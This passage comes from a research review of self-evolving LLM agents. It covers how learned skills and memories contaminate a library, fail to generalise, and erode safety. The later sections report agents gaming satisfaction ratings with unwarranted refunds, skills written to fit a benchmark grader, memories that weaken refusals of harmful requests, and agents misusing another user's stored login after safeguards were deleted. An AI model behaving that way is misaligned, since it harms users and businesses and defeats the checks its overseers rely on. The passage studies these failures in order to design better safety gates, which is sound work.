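The quantity of text could also explain the ungated decline. By the fifth round, the agent had all 179 skills in its context for every task. In *EconSkills* (2026), a web agent looking up economic data solved 28.1 percent of 360 tasks with no skills and 28.3 percent when software retrieved five relevant ones. With all 50 skills in context, it solved only 11.4 percent. Retrieving a few skills per task might therefore have prevented some of the decline on Terminal-Bench without any gate. Quantity isn't the only factor, since the version without replay did slightly worse with 45 skills than the version without joint selection did with 58. A run with 37 skills picked at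 random from the ungated library would help separate the effects of quantity and quality.

Shang and colleagues also tried the final libraries, unchanged, on 200 tasks from InterCode NL2Bash, where the agent turns a written request into a single command. The gated library solved 138 tasks, the ungated one 131, and the handwritten skills 115. If the first two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the 3.5-point lead would be

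√(0.69 × 0.31/200 + 0.655 × 0.345/200) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 points. The 95 percent interval would run from about −6 to +13 points, so the lead is well within sampling error. Both libraries faced the same tasks, which allows a more sensitive paired test, but a lead of seven tasks would be significant only if the libraries disagreed on nine tasks or fewer. That is unlikely for libraries of such different size and content. Shang and colleagues suggest that the ungated library did less harm here because short tasks draw on few skills.

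### Why deleting a bad skill may not be enough

A skill in the agent's context affects what the agent does, and new skills are written from records of that work. If the assistant has learned to drop filters after an empty search, its records will contain many unfiltered searches. A model that uses those records to write a skill for comparing medication lists may copy the habit without mentioning the original skill. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

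In Shang and colleagues' experiment, the agent wrote a faulty skill in the third round for resolving conflicts in Git, a system that tracks changes to code. It wrote two related skills in the fourth round. After the researchers deleted the faulty skill, the two related skills remained, and the agent still failed four of the seven Git tasks in the final test set. It isn't clear how many of those failures the faulty skill caused, because there is no score for the seven tasks from before it appeared.

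Broader evidence suggests that bad stored rules can lead to more bad rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a rule as bad if runs that retrieved it had a success rate at least 5 percentage points lower than runs that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points in one setting. But an agent may retrieve a rule and its descendants mainly for hard tasks, which would make them all look bad even if they did no harm. The three researchers also state that they had not checked these figures against the underlying logs. *SkillFlow* (2026) reports that incorrect early skills can keep lowering an agent's performance.

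After the fifth round, Shang and colleagues tried to undo the damage in their ungated library by deleting eight skills they had identified as harmful, and then the lineage of those skills. The scores below are their more exact figures for the same 50 tasks.

| Library | Solved (%) | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Round three, the reported peak | 62.3 | |
| Round five | 50.0 | |
| Round five without the eight harmful skills | 51.7 | 1.7 |
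| Round five without those skills and their lineage | 56.7 | 6.7 |

The agent did not recover 5.6 of the 12.3 points it had lost. Shang and colleagues conclude that the contamination is "structurally irreversible" and that no later operation can restore the earlier state. Their experiment doesn't support this, because they only deleted items from the late library. The model's weights had not changed and the skills are text, so reloading the 105 skills from round three would give the agent exactly the library it had when it scored 62.3 percent. It would lose the 74 skills added since, some of them probably useful, but a developer could test those again one at a time.

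The 6.7-point figure also leaves it unclear how the cleanup defined lineage. Shang and colleagues define a skill's descendants as all the skills written while it was in context. The ungated agent had its whole library in context, so by this definition every skill from rounds four and five descends from every skill in round three. Deleting a bad round-three skill and all its descendants would leave the round-three library without that skill, which should score close to the peak. So either the cleanup used a narrower definition, or some of the eight skills came so early that removing their descendants also removed many good skills.

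Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also argue that the damage doesn't have to be permanent, since a developer can delete the descendants too. But deleting rules doesn't alter the records of past runs, and if the agent learns from those records again, it may write the same bad rule. A developer who restores an earlier library therefore also needs to restore the run records from the same date, or at least keep the later records away from the model that writes skills.

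An operator can restore a snapshot without knowing which skill caused the trouble. GRASP saves versions of its library for this purpose, and *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) returns to the best-scoring version whenever an update lowers performance. But someone has to measure each version to know which one to restore, and the best-scoring version may still contain harmful skills. The round-three library may already have contained several of the eight harmful skills. If the hospital's date-filter skill had been hiding old allergies since the first week, every later snapshot would contain that skill too.

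Repair can be more selective if the agent records where each item came from. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that first withdraws everything derived from a faulty item. It then rebuilds the derived items from sound material and returns each one to use only after it and everything it depends on have passed validation. With complete records of origin, the agent's exposure to invalid memories was zero, compared with 70 to 94 percent in systems without this kind of repair. Low exposure doesn't guarantee correct answers, however, and few agents keep complete records. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that condenses its history into summaries may destroy the links that a repair would follow. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues advise developers to isolate a suspect item and record its lineage before deleting it.

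Some errors are also easier to trace than others. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes software that reruns the step that produced a faulty memory. The software isolates an unsupported derived memory only if it repeats a specific detail, such as a number, date or identifier, that appears in the faulty memory and in no sound one. This would catch a wrong potassium value that had spread through several notes, but it would probably miss the habit of dropping filters, which has no distinctive detail to match.

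### Memories that repeat mistakes

Many agents store complete examples of past work without drawing general rules from them. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2026, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents. One answers clinicians' questions by writing code to search hospital records. For each new question, it retrieves the four most similar past questions and the code it wrote for them.

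The researchers found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, whether or not that output was right. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples, and the researchers compared four rules for adding more. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved by agents using GPT-4o-mini.

| Rule for adding memories | Hospital records | Driving | Network intrusion |
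|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add only what matches the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

On hospital records, the agent that added everything ended up with 2,411 memories and scored lower than it did with only the original 100. Under the strictest rule, it kept 1,012 memories and scored three times as high as when it added everything. Xiong and colleagues present this rule as a stand-in for human review, but it compares each result with the correct answer, so it represents a reviewer who never makes a mistake, and a busy clinician would do worse.

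To check that stored errors were responsible, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced its past outputs with correct ones, and performance improved at once. The gap between the agent's normal performance and this error-free version widened over time when the agent stored everything or whatever a language model approved, but closed under the strictest rule.

Xiong and colleagues deleted stored examples that an agent had retrieved several times with poor results, which helped only when the results were judged reliably. When they judged results against known answers, the score on hospital records rose from 38.9 to 42.7 percent. When a language model judged the results, the intrusion detector's score fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, apparently because the model threw out good examples. Deleting examples that the agent rarely retrieved was safer, and cut the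 hospital agent's collection from 1,012 to 302 with no loss of accuracy.

An agent can get a correct result and still draw the wrong lesson from it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, therefore test each lesson before the agent may store it. The lesson has to specify when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect, and how software can check that result. The agent then tries the lesson temporarily on three groups of tasks: 8 where it should help, 16 chosen to reveal whether the agent applies it where it shouldn't, and 16 that the agent already solves. For the date-filter lesson, the second group should include the question from the doctor who mentions a rash in the past week while asking about any past reaction to antibiotics.

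By default, the agent stores the lesson if it raises the average score on the first group by at least 3 points, fails on no more than 5 percent of the second, and lowers the average on the third by no more than 1 point. One failure in 16 is 6.25 percent, so the 5 percent limit allows none. A lesson that misfires in one such case in ten would still pass all 16 tests almost one time in five. If a lesson helps but fails in an identifiable kind of case, the software narrows the conditions under which the lesson applies once and tests it again.

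In one run, 104 of 380 proposed lessons passed. Another 101 had helped enough on the first group, but the gate rejected them because they failed an average of 23 percent of the cases designed to expose misuse. An agent that tested lessons only on similar tasks would have stored about as many of these lessons as sound ones.

Without the second group of tests, the share of stored lessons that proved harmful rose from 3.6 to 10.6 percent. Average scores would barely have revealed this, since success on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, fell only from 39.8 to 37.4 percent. Having a language model judge the lessons instead of measuring their effects in tests lowered success to 36.7 percent. Success fell furthest, to 35.6 percent, when the agent wrote lessons as free text without stating when they apply. Part of the benefit therefore comes from how the lessons are written, which takes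 far less work than running 40 test tasks.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou test an agent that stores no lessons, which avoids the question of which ones to store. It keeps records of past runs, uses the relevant ones to write guidance for each new task, and then discards the guidance. Discarding the guidance beat keeping it in each of four comparisons, including by 28 points for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks and by 3 points for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks. They also had GPT-5.5 screen each lesson before the agent stored it. On simulated shopping tasks, this screening raised the score of an ordinary lesson-storing agent from 38.7 to 46.0 percent, but adding screened lessons to the agent that normally stores none lowered its score from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

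In that screening, a model read each lesson but didn't test it by replay on held-out tasks, so a library tested the way GRASP tests its own might do better. Discarding lessons would still leave mistakes in the stored records, and Xiong and colleagues' agents repeated errors from that kind of record. Discarding lessons would also leave the hospital's clinician with no fixed text to approve, because the assistant would write new guidance for every request.

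## Experiments on whether learned skills work on new tasks

A learned skill is useful only if it helps with requests that nobody had made when the agent wrote it. On one benchmark's new task types, three of five models did worse with GRASP's skills than with no skills. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied an easier case, new tasks of a familiar type, such as editing spreadsheets other than the ones the agent learned on.

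They tested five methods that repeatedly rewrite a skill using feedback from training tasks:

- SkillGen compares successful runs with failed ones.
- Trace2Skill merges lessons from many runs.
- SkillOpt makes a few edits at a time to one document and keeps them only if the score on held-out validation tasks rises.
- EvoSkill grows a folder of skills and keeps the versions that do best on validation tasks.
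- GEPA keeps several candidate texts that do well on different tasks.

For comparison, the researchers included a one-shot skill, which the model wrote once and never revised. Every method used the same agent, tasks and model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, which both wrote and used the skills. Most benchmarks had 40 training, 20 validation and 40 test tasks. The researchers withheld the test tasks until each method had selected its final skill.

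### How much of the gain carries over

Let a(s) be the percentage of tasks the agent solves with skill s, and a(∅) the percentage it solves with no skill. Piao and colleagues define

training gain = a(s) − a(∅) on the training tasks,

test gain = a(s) − a(∅) on the test tasks,

retention = test gain − training gain.

EvoSkill's spreadsheet skill raised the agent's score from 42.5 to 60 percent on training tasks, a gain of 17.5 points, and from 27.5 to 30 percent on test tasks, a gain of 2.5 points. Retention, the test gain minus the training gain, was therefore −15 points. The agent's score with the skill fell by more than that, 30 points, because the test tasks were harder, which also lowered its score without the skill by 15 points.

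For all 36 results, the table shows the training gain and then the test gain, both calculated from the published scores. SWE-bench contains bugs in real code, HealthBench contains clinicians' questions, and SciVis covers scientific visualisations. RBioBench, which the researchers built, requires programs in the statistical language R for clinical trials (Clinical) or bioinformatics (Omics).

| Method | Spreadsheets | Clinical | Omics | SWE-bench | HealthBench | SciVis |
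|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 10.0 / 5.0 | 0 / 5.9 | 0 / −4.4 | 7.5 / 2.5 | 4.3 / 4.7 | −0.8 / −0.7 |
| SkillGen | 12.5 / 5.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −4.4 | 7.5 / 5.0 | 6.8 / 6.9 | 0 / 3.1 |
| Trace2Skill | 12.5 / 10.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2.5 / −2.5 | 5.6 / 5.8 | −0.2 / −3.5 |
| SkillOpt | 25.0 / 12.5 | −27.5 / 0 | −27.5 / −13.1 | 10.0 / 7.5 | 10.0 / 8.0 | −1.3 / 1.4 |
| EvoSkill | 17.5 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 5.9 | 2.5 / 0 | 10.0 / 5.0 | 9.3 / 8.5 | −0.8 / −2.1 |
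| GEPA | 5.0 / −7.5 | −2.5 / −5.9 | −2.5 / −13.1 | 7.5 / 2.5 | 7.1 / 6.2 | 0.4 / 0.6 |

Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved on their training tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on the test tasks, thirteen kept part of it and three kept none. Ten of the 36 test scores fell below the score with no skill.

The losses varied a lot between benchmarks. For the six methods combined, skills kept a third of their training gain on spreadsheets, less than half on SWE-bench and 93 percent on HealthBench, even though HealthBench's test questions came from medical specialties absent from training.

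The split into five, thirteen and three is less reliable than it looks, because a single test task is worth between 2.5 and 5.9 points. EvoSkill wrote one skill for both parts of RBioBench, and it gained one task in training. In testing, the skill gained one task on Clinical and none on Omics, so it counts among both the five that kept their full training gain and the three that kept none. Three more of the five are HealthBench skills whose test gain exceeded their training gain by less than half a point.

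Repeated rewriting can't explain all of the loss either, because the one-shot skill also kept only half its gain on spreadsheets and a third on SWE-bench. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the one-shot skill scored 2.2 points higher on the test tasks than no skill. EvoSkill, the best of the five learning methods on this measure, scored 3.3 points higher than no skill, so up to twenty rounds of learning added about one point to the model's first attempt.

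Eight of the ten test scores below the no-skill baseline came from skills that had not improved on the training tasks either. A rule requiring each finished skill to beat the baseline on both the training and validation tasks would have rejected all ten. It would also have rejected eight of the 21 results that beat the baseline on the test tasks. The rule was derived from these results, so it needs a trial on fresh data, but applying it requires only a few extra runs.

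SkillOpt's gate compares each edit only with the current skill, never with no skill. With the finished RBioBench skill, the agent solved 25 percent of validation tasks, against 45 percent with no skill. If the starting skill is bad, every edit can improve it and still leave the agent worse off than with no skill. That may be what happened here, though Piao and colleagues don't explain the result. Oddly, the agent also solved only 6 of the 40 training tasks with this skill, but 17 of the 40 test tasks.

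### Other models and more distant tasks

*SkillOpt* reports much better results. Its method equaled or beat competing methods in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. It raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.8 to 80.7 percent on separate SpreadsheetBench test tasks, while Piao and colleagues saw a rise from 27.5 to 40 percent with Qwen3-Coder.

Part of the difference probably comes from the model that writes the edits. The small GPT-5.4-nano's spreadsheet score rose by 19.0 points when GPT-5.5 wrote them and by 11.9 when GPT-5.4-nano wrote its own. The number of training tasks matters too. GPT-5.5 scored 47.5 percent on spreadsheets with one training example and 78.0 percent with the full training set. Because Piao and colleagues used only one model and 40 training tasks on most benchmarks, their retention figures may not apply to a developer with a stronger model and more data.

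One of SkillOpt's spreadsheet rules tells the agent to write fixed values even if the request mentions a formula, because the benchmark's grader reads the values in cells. This rule would score well on any test set from the same benchmark. But a user who asks for a formula usually wants the result to update when the data changes. Retention can't reveal this problem, because the training and test tasks share a grader.

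Tasks further from the training set are harder still. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) measures gains on a scale where a negative value means doing worse than an agent that doesn't learn. SkillOpt and a similar method, SkillGrad, scored 0.763 and 0.555 on tasks close to their training tasks, but −0.273 and −0.383 on tasks that required transfer. Two other methods preserved more of the agent's existing abilities but also produced no gains on the transfer tasks, so testing only for regressions would not have identified a skill that generalises.

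The developers' own transfer results are more favourable. A skill that SkillOpt learned on one set of olympiad mathematics problems raised scores on another set by 1.3 to 3.7 points. *EvoSkill* (2026) also presents its skills as transferring between tasks, but leaves a deeper study of transfer to future work. Piao and colleagues did not test transfer to a different type of task.

### How a fix becomes an over-general rule

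Piao and colleagues illustrate the problem with two edits from one SkillOpt run on RBioBench. In the second round, SkillOpt proposed adding some general checks, which raised the training score slightly and the test score by 10 points. In the ninth round, it proposed instructing the agent to create a summary file every time, instead of only when a task requires one. This raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the test score by 5. A developer looking only at training scores would have considered both edits improvements.

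The second edit probably passed SkillOpt's validation check, because Piao and colleagues quote the same rule from a finished skill. However, they describe both edits as proposals and give no validation score for either. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if the edited skill scores higher on validation than the current one, and with 20 validation tasks, one extra success is enough.

The same thing could happen to the hospital's date-filter skill. Suppose the skill applies only when a request names a period, and the assistant fails to apply it to several requests that say "since Monday". An edit that adds a date filter to every search would fix those failures. It would also hide the penicillin allergy from 2009 whenever a doctor asked about past reactions, and the gate would catch this only if the validation tasks included enough questions about old records.

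Other finished skills had similar faults. One assumed that every task used the same column names and output file, and another applied a checklist to every task without saying when it was relevant. Some general rules helped, such as the checks from the second round. The harmful rules tied every task to a particular column, file or output. Piao and colleagues chose these cases as examples and did not count how often the fault occurs. The effects are also small in absolute terms. If they scored each edit on all 40 RBioBench test tasks, the agent solved two fewer tasks with the harmful edit.

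### What a reader can tell from the text

These faults are visible in the wording, so a careful reader might catch them without running anything. Piao and colleagues tested this by giving a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only the text of each finished skill. The model rated each skill on five questions, with the most weight on whether the skill describes a reusable procedure or copies details from particular tasks. The others were whether the skill states when its rules apply, whether an agent can act on them, how it handles failures, and whether it is short and clear.

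The researchers then compared every pair of skills from the same benchmark. In 108 of 126 pairs, the skill with the higher rating also had the higher test score. Ten of the other 18 pairs tied on the test, and in the remaining eight the higher-rated skill scored lower.

The model agreed with the tests on only 13 of the 21 spreadsheet pairs, which accounts for seven of its eight errors. On the other five benchmarks, it made one error in 96 untied pairs. That is fewer than expected, because many of those pairs differ by a single test task, and running the tests again would probably change the order of some.

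*VISE* (2026) shows that results on individual tasks can vary between repeated tests even when the average barely changes. Two evaluations of the SkillEvolver method on the same 81 tasks gave average gains of 25.6 and 25.0 points, but of the 36 tasks that improved in at least one evaluation, only 17 improved in both. Piao and colleagues used a setting that removes most of the randomness from the model's output, which should make their scores more stable. Even so, before a developer relies on the comparison, someone else should repeat it with the rating questions fixed beforehand.

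The model did much worse with single edits. For 45 edits from the training runs, it estimated the chances that each would fix a validation task and that it would break one. The researchers combined the two estimates and compared the result with the actual change in test score. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.39 for 21 spreadsheet edits and about zero for 24 RBioBench edits. With so few edits, even 0.39 could be due to chance. The model predicted that both of the example edits would do harm, including the one that raised the test score by 10 points.

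Noisy measurements may explain some of this failure. A typical edit changes the result on a handful of tasks, partly through luck that no reader can predict. But a developer deciding whether to promote an edit faces the same noise.

A reviewer who approves an update from a text comparison, which shows only the changed lines, is judging a single edit. Piao and colleagues' result doesn't support relying on that judgement to decide whether the edit helps. It also doesn't show that people would do as badly, since a clinician knows what doctors ask for and how the records are kept. The evidence on human reviewers comes from other studies. For now, the reviewer should at least see the edit's test results and the full text of the resulting skill. Reading the skill can still catch faults that the tests miss, such as the benchmark's own drug codes in GRASP's opioid skill.

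### Writing a fresh skill for each task

To avoid over-general rules, Piao and colleagues propose Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), which keeps a guide to writing skills instead of the skills themselves. For each task, the model reads the guide, the request, the input files and the available tools, then writes a skill for that task alone. The agent uses the skill, checks its own output, may retry once, and then discards the skill. Column and file names therefore can't carry over from one task to the next.

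The guide starts as a text written by people and has six parts, covering steps such as choosing sources, writing the procedure and checking the result. After a failure, the model looks for the first step that went wrong and rewrites only the part of the guide that should have prevented it. Software then runs the old and new guides on the same validation tasks. If the new guide repairs R tasks and breaks B, GSO accepts it only if

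R − 2B > 0.

An edit passes if it repairs five tasks and breaks two, but fails if it repairs four and breaks two. Enough repairs can therefore offset any regression. For HealthBench, the researchers added stricter conditions, which are closer to what a hospital would need. The average has to rise in at least three of five medical specialties, no specialty may fall by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a safety-critical regression carries an extra penalty.

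On most benchmarks, one repair with no regression is enough for acceptance, which may be too lenient given how much results can vary. In one comparison in *VISE*, a method earned full marks on 50 tasks in each of two evaluations, but nine of those 50 tasks differed between the two.

GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, beating the best existing method by margins ranging from 4.3 points on HealthBench to 22.5 on SWE-bench. On spreadsheets it scored 60 percent, compared with 40 percent for SkillOpt. These differences are large, but GSO's agent also had a check and a possible retry on every test task, and the others didn't. The comparison also lacks a version that uses the original guide without any learning. Piao and colleagues accept that their results support the method as a whole and can't show which part produces the gain.

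Less overfitting can't be the full explanation. It could prevent a gain from shrinking on new tasks, but GSO's gain on spreadsheets grew from 12.5 points in training to 32.5 on the test. The gain also grew on four other benchmarks and shrank only on HealthBench, by 5.2 points.

GSO's gate tests the guide, but the agent uses each new skill without testing or approval. A good guide can still lead to a bad skill. For example, when the doctor mentions a recent rash, the model could write a seven-day filter into the instructions for that request. The error would not carry over to later skills, but the answer would still omit the old allergy.

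The hospital's clinician could approve the guide but not the instructions the assistant follows for a particular patient. To investigate a missed allergy, the hospital would need to keep a copy of every temporary skill. It would also need controls that work whatever the skill contains, such as code that blocks access to other patients' records.

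## Experiments on changes that raise task success and lower safety

GRASP and SkillOpt promote an edit if the agent then scores higher on its test tasks. These are ordinary, legitimate requests, so refusing one never raises the score. Asking for confirmation rarely raises it either, and may lower it if the question uses up one of a limited number of actions. Suppose the hospital assistant learns to place repeat orders without checking with the doctor. If the marking software only compares each order with a stored solution, the new skill saves a step and passes, because the test contains no case in which the doctor would have refused.

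### A refund agent that learns from ratings

In an invented example, an online shop's assistant learns from satisfaction ratings of 1 to 5. After a few generous refunds receive the top rating, it writes a candidate memory: "Customers who complain are happier with a refund, so offer one." The shop compares the candidate with the incumbent on 100 held-out conversations.

| Conversations | Number | Average rating, incumbent | Average rating, candidate |
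|---|---|---|---|
| Other questions | 60 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Refund due under the shop's policy | 25 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Refund not due | 15 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| All | 100 | 3.97 | 4.36 |

Even a gate with a limit on regressions would promote this memory if no customer is less satisfied than before. But the shop has paid 15 refunds of £40 that it didn't owe, a total of £600. To catch this, the shop needs to count refunds that break its policy separately, and that count rises from 0 to 15.

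*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a simulation in which a customer-service agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for 100 rounds. The researchers tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, then abruptly got worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started to associate refunds with high ratings. The result shows how the problem can arise, but one run with ten requests per test is too little to estimate its frequency.

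The researchers also wrote misleading memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the memories. With them, the average unsafe rate was 71.8 percent. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Telling the models to treat memories as references instead of rules lowered the rate to 51.4 percent. Because the researchers wrote the memories, these figures measure how readily models follow a misleading pattern.

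### Loss through memories

An agent's memories of ordinary work can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix software bugs for three rounds and summarise the strategies that worked. They then asked it for harmful programs. It refused 99.4 percent of these requests without the strategies and 54.4 percent with them, while the share it fulfilled rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent that its memories were only references raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

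Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same direction of change in a broader test. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gathered memories from legitimate web or household tasks, then received harmful requests with the three most relevant memories in context. The share of harmful requests that the agents carried out rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, it rose from 47 to 59 percent on harmful browser tasks, from 49 to 52 percent on a second set of web tasks, and from 22 to 30 percent in a simulated household.

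Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of the harmful browser requests without memories, 38 percent with the extra instructions and 51 percent with the memories. The content of the memories therefore caused the increase.

Some of the increase comes from better-formatted output rather than weaker caution. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memories had turned a safe result into an unsafe one. In up to 17 percent of the browser cases and 18 to 39 percent of the household ones, depending on the model, the memories had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so the agent could complete a harmful task it had previously failed. In most other cases, the memories supplied steps that were harmless in their original setting.

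Adding memories of past refusals largely prevented the increase for GPT-4o, but the agent then completed fewer legitimate tasks, apparently because it refused too often. A gate therefore needs to test both harmful requests and legitimate ones that resemble them, since an agent can pass a test of only harmful requests by refusing everything.

### Loss through skills and tools

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small models with and without skills drawn from successful legitimate work. The tests used 316 pairs of related requests, one legitimate and one harmful, covering household tasks, online services and computer use. The main safety measure is the share of harmful requests on which the agent takes at least one prohibited action.

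Skills raised both success on legitimate tasks and the unsafe rate by an average of 10.3 percentage points. The unsafe rate rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone, but with general guidance on carrying out tasks, it microwaved the phone even though it had recognised the danger. Skills written by experts had much the same effect, so the problem isn't limited to lessons that agents write for themselves.

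Qwen3-30B handled 151 of the harmful requests safely without skills, but 50 of these became unsafe when it had skills. Only 11 of the 165 results that were unsafe without skills became safe. In 24 of the 50 new failures, the agent took a prohibited action but didn't finish the harmful task, so a gate that counts only completed harm would miss almost half of them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a gate based only on task success. GPT-5.4-nano proposed revisions to each model's skills for 100 steps on two of the benchmarks, and software selected revisions by their results on legitimate validation tasks. Success on legitimate tasks rose by another 9.6 points and the unsafe rate by another 4.9. Every final skill library had a higher unsafe rate than the version it started from.

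The text that makes a skill useful appears to be largely the same text that makes it risky. The unsafe rate was 53.4 percent with skills that matched the request, 43.4 percent with random skills from the same library, and 39.1 percent with unrelated text of equal length. Deleting the step-by-step procedure from the matched skills lowered Qwen3-30B's unsafe rate on household tasks from 86.7 to 67.3 percent, but skills without their procedures are unlikely to help much.

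The evidence on tools is weaker. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent could build a tool for a harmless job, then reuse it in a second task where a security flaw would matter. Across eight models, 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely, but the study didn't include agents that don't save tools, so it doesn't measure whether saving them lowered safety. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names and telephone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. Agents also rarely noticed harmful code planted in an outside tool.

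*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests for failures of this kind in a simulated personal assistant. It contains 48 sequences in which the agent first learns from ordinary tasks and then takes safety tests with learning switched off. The agent can change its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills. For example, it might learn to combine a user's calendar, emails and insurance records for a medical appointment, then disclose too much from the same records to an employer.

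Learning raised task completion in all but one combination of model and changeable agent part, but every combination produced safety failures that the researchers traced to earlier updates. Their software searched for tasks on which the learning agent acted unsafely and an otherwise identical non-learning agent stayed safe, so the results don't measure how common such failures are. The search could help a developer find test cases for a gate.

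### Loss through workflows

A workflow can become less safe without anyone writing a questionable instruction. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, software that rearranges an agent's model calls, to improve Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's results on programming exercises. AFlow started with a single call and ended with a workflow that generates three answers independently and has the model choose among them. The share of harmful coding requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the share it fulfilled rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

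The researchers found that the choosing step preferred detailed answers, including harmful ones. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If each attempt refused independently 36.3 percent of the time, all three would refuse in

0.363³ ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 percent of cases. Three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent, but a step that passes over refusals whenever it has another answer could account for most of the drop. A safety reminder in that step raised refusals only to 13.1 percent.

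### When information becomes an instruction

In these experiments, material that was harmless where the agent learned it became harmful when the agent used it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues make this the central point of their survey, arguing that legitimate content can become unsafe when an agent keeps it longer, gives it more authority, or applies it more widely than its original conditions justified.

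Suppose the shop announces on its website in January that it refunds late parcels in full. The assistant correctly tells a customer about the offer. It also saves the sentence from the website as a memory, and a later revision copies that memory into its standing instructions. In March, after the offer has ended, the assistant is still refunding every late parcel. The wording hasn't changed, but information about one promotion has become a rule for every conversation. A scan for harmful text would miss this, so the gate must also check how the agent is allowed to use the text.

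*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) reports a change of this kind in an agent that keeps notes of login details. The prompt optimiser GEPA left the wording of the safety rules unchanged in all three runs, but in two of them it rewrote the template for the notes so that a stored login became an instruction to log in with it. The original model still behaved safely with the rewritten versions. A weaker model, Qwen3-30B, used another person's login in 2 of 40 test runs with one rewritten version and 5 of 40 with the other, but in none of 80 with the original version.

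Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that the way past work is presented affects safety. Qwen3-30B's unsafe rate on household tasks was 86.7 percent when they gave it skills written from records of past work, and 70.7 percent when they gave it the original records. Turning records into skills also changes their wording and length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of presenting them as instructions.

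Chen and colleagues follow stored content from the selection of an update, through storage and later use, to harm and attempted recovery. Most of the research they reviewed covers the middle of this chain: admitting content, retrieving it, acting on it, and containing the immediate damage. They suggest, as a possible mechanism, that repeatedly selecting successful updates could shift what the agent proposes later. In Zhang and colleagues' 100-step experiment, selecting for success made the libraries less safe, which supports part of this mechanism.

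Recovery is the least tested part. It has to cover every place from which the influence could return, while one successful route is enough to demonstrate an attack. For example, stopping one improper refund would not show that the shop's assistant no longer had the January rule.

### Safety tests at the gate

The most detailed evidence on adding safety tests to a gate comes from So and colleagues, who ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In some tasks, the agent's notes contain another user's working login, which the agent has no right to use. Four written safeguards protect against its use: a label naming each login's owner, a comparison with the user's own login details, a check of the account after logging in, and a general warning.

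In most loops, software proposed deleting one safeguard in each of eight rounds. The gate compared the old and new versions on 40 tasks, about four of which contained another user's login. The table shows the results of six loops for each of five gates, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An agent counts as unsafe if it misuses a login in more than 5 percent of the tasks where it could. The original agent solved 40 percent of ordinary tasks.

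| Gate | Loops that ended unsafe | Misuse after a switch to Qwen3-30B (%) | Ordinary tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher success | 5 of 6 | 48 | 36 |
| Higher success, no new harm in the 40 tasks | 1 of 6 | 40 | 41 |
| Higher success, passes 120 extra safety runs | 0 of 6 | 21 | 44 |
| Higher success, still safe if any one safeguard fails | 0 of 6 | 4 | 37 |
| Statistically significant rise in success | 0 of 6 | 0.4 | 39 |

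With the original model, safety tests kept most agents from becoming unsafe without clearly reducing task success. The gate that checked for harm in the 40 tasks detected it in 14 of 18 deletions that made a safe agent unsafe, but in only 2 of 29 deletions that left the agent safe with fewer backup safeguards.

A test can easily miss the loss of a reserve safeguard because the remaining ones still prevent the harm. Even if the new version misused logins in 5 percent of the relevant tasks, the chance of seeing this at least once in four tasks would be only

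1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19.

Losing a backup safeguard matters when something else changes, such as the model. An agent that had lost the label naming each login's owner could be safe with DeepSeek but unsafe with Qwen3-30B, which relied mainly on that label. The effect was much smaller with two stronger models, and few developers would choose Qwen3-30B for this work because it solved only about 5 percent of ordinary tasks. Developers should still repeat the safety tests after changing the model.

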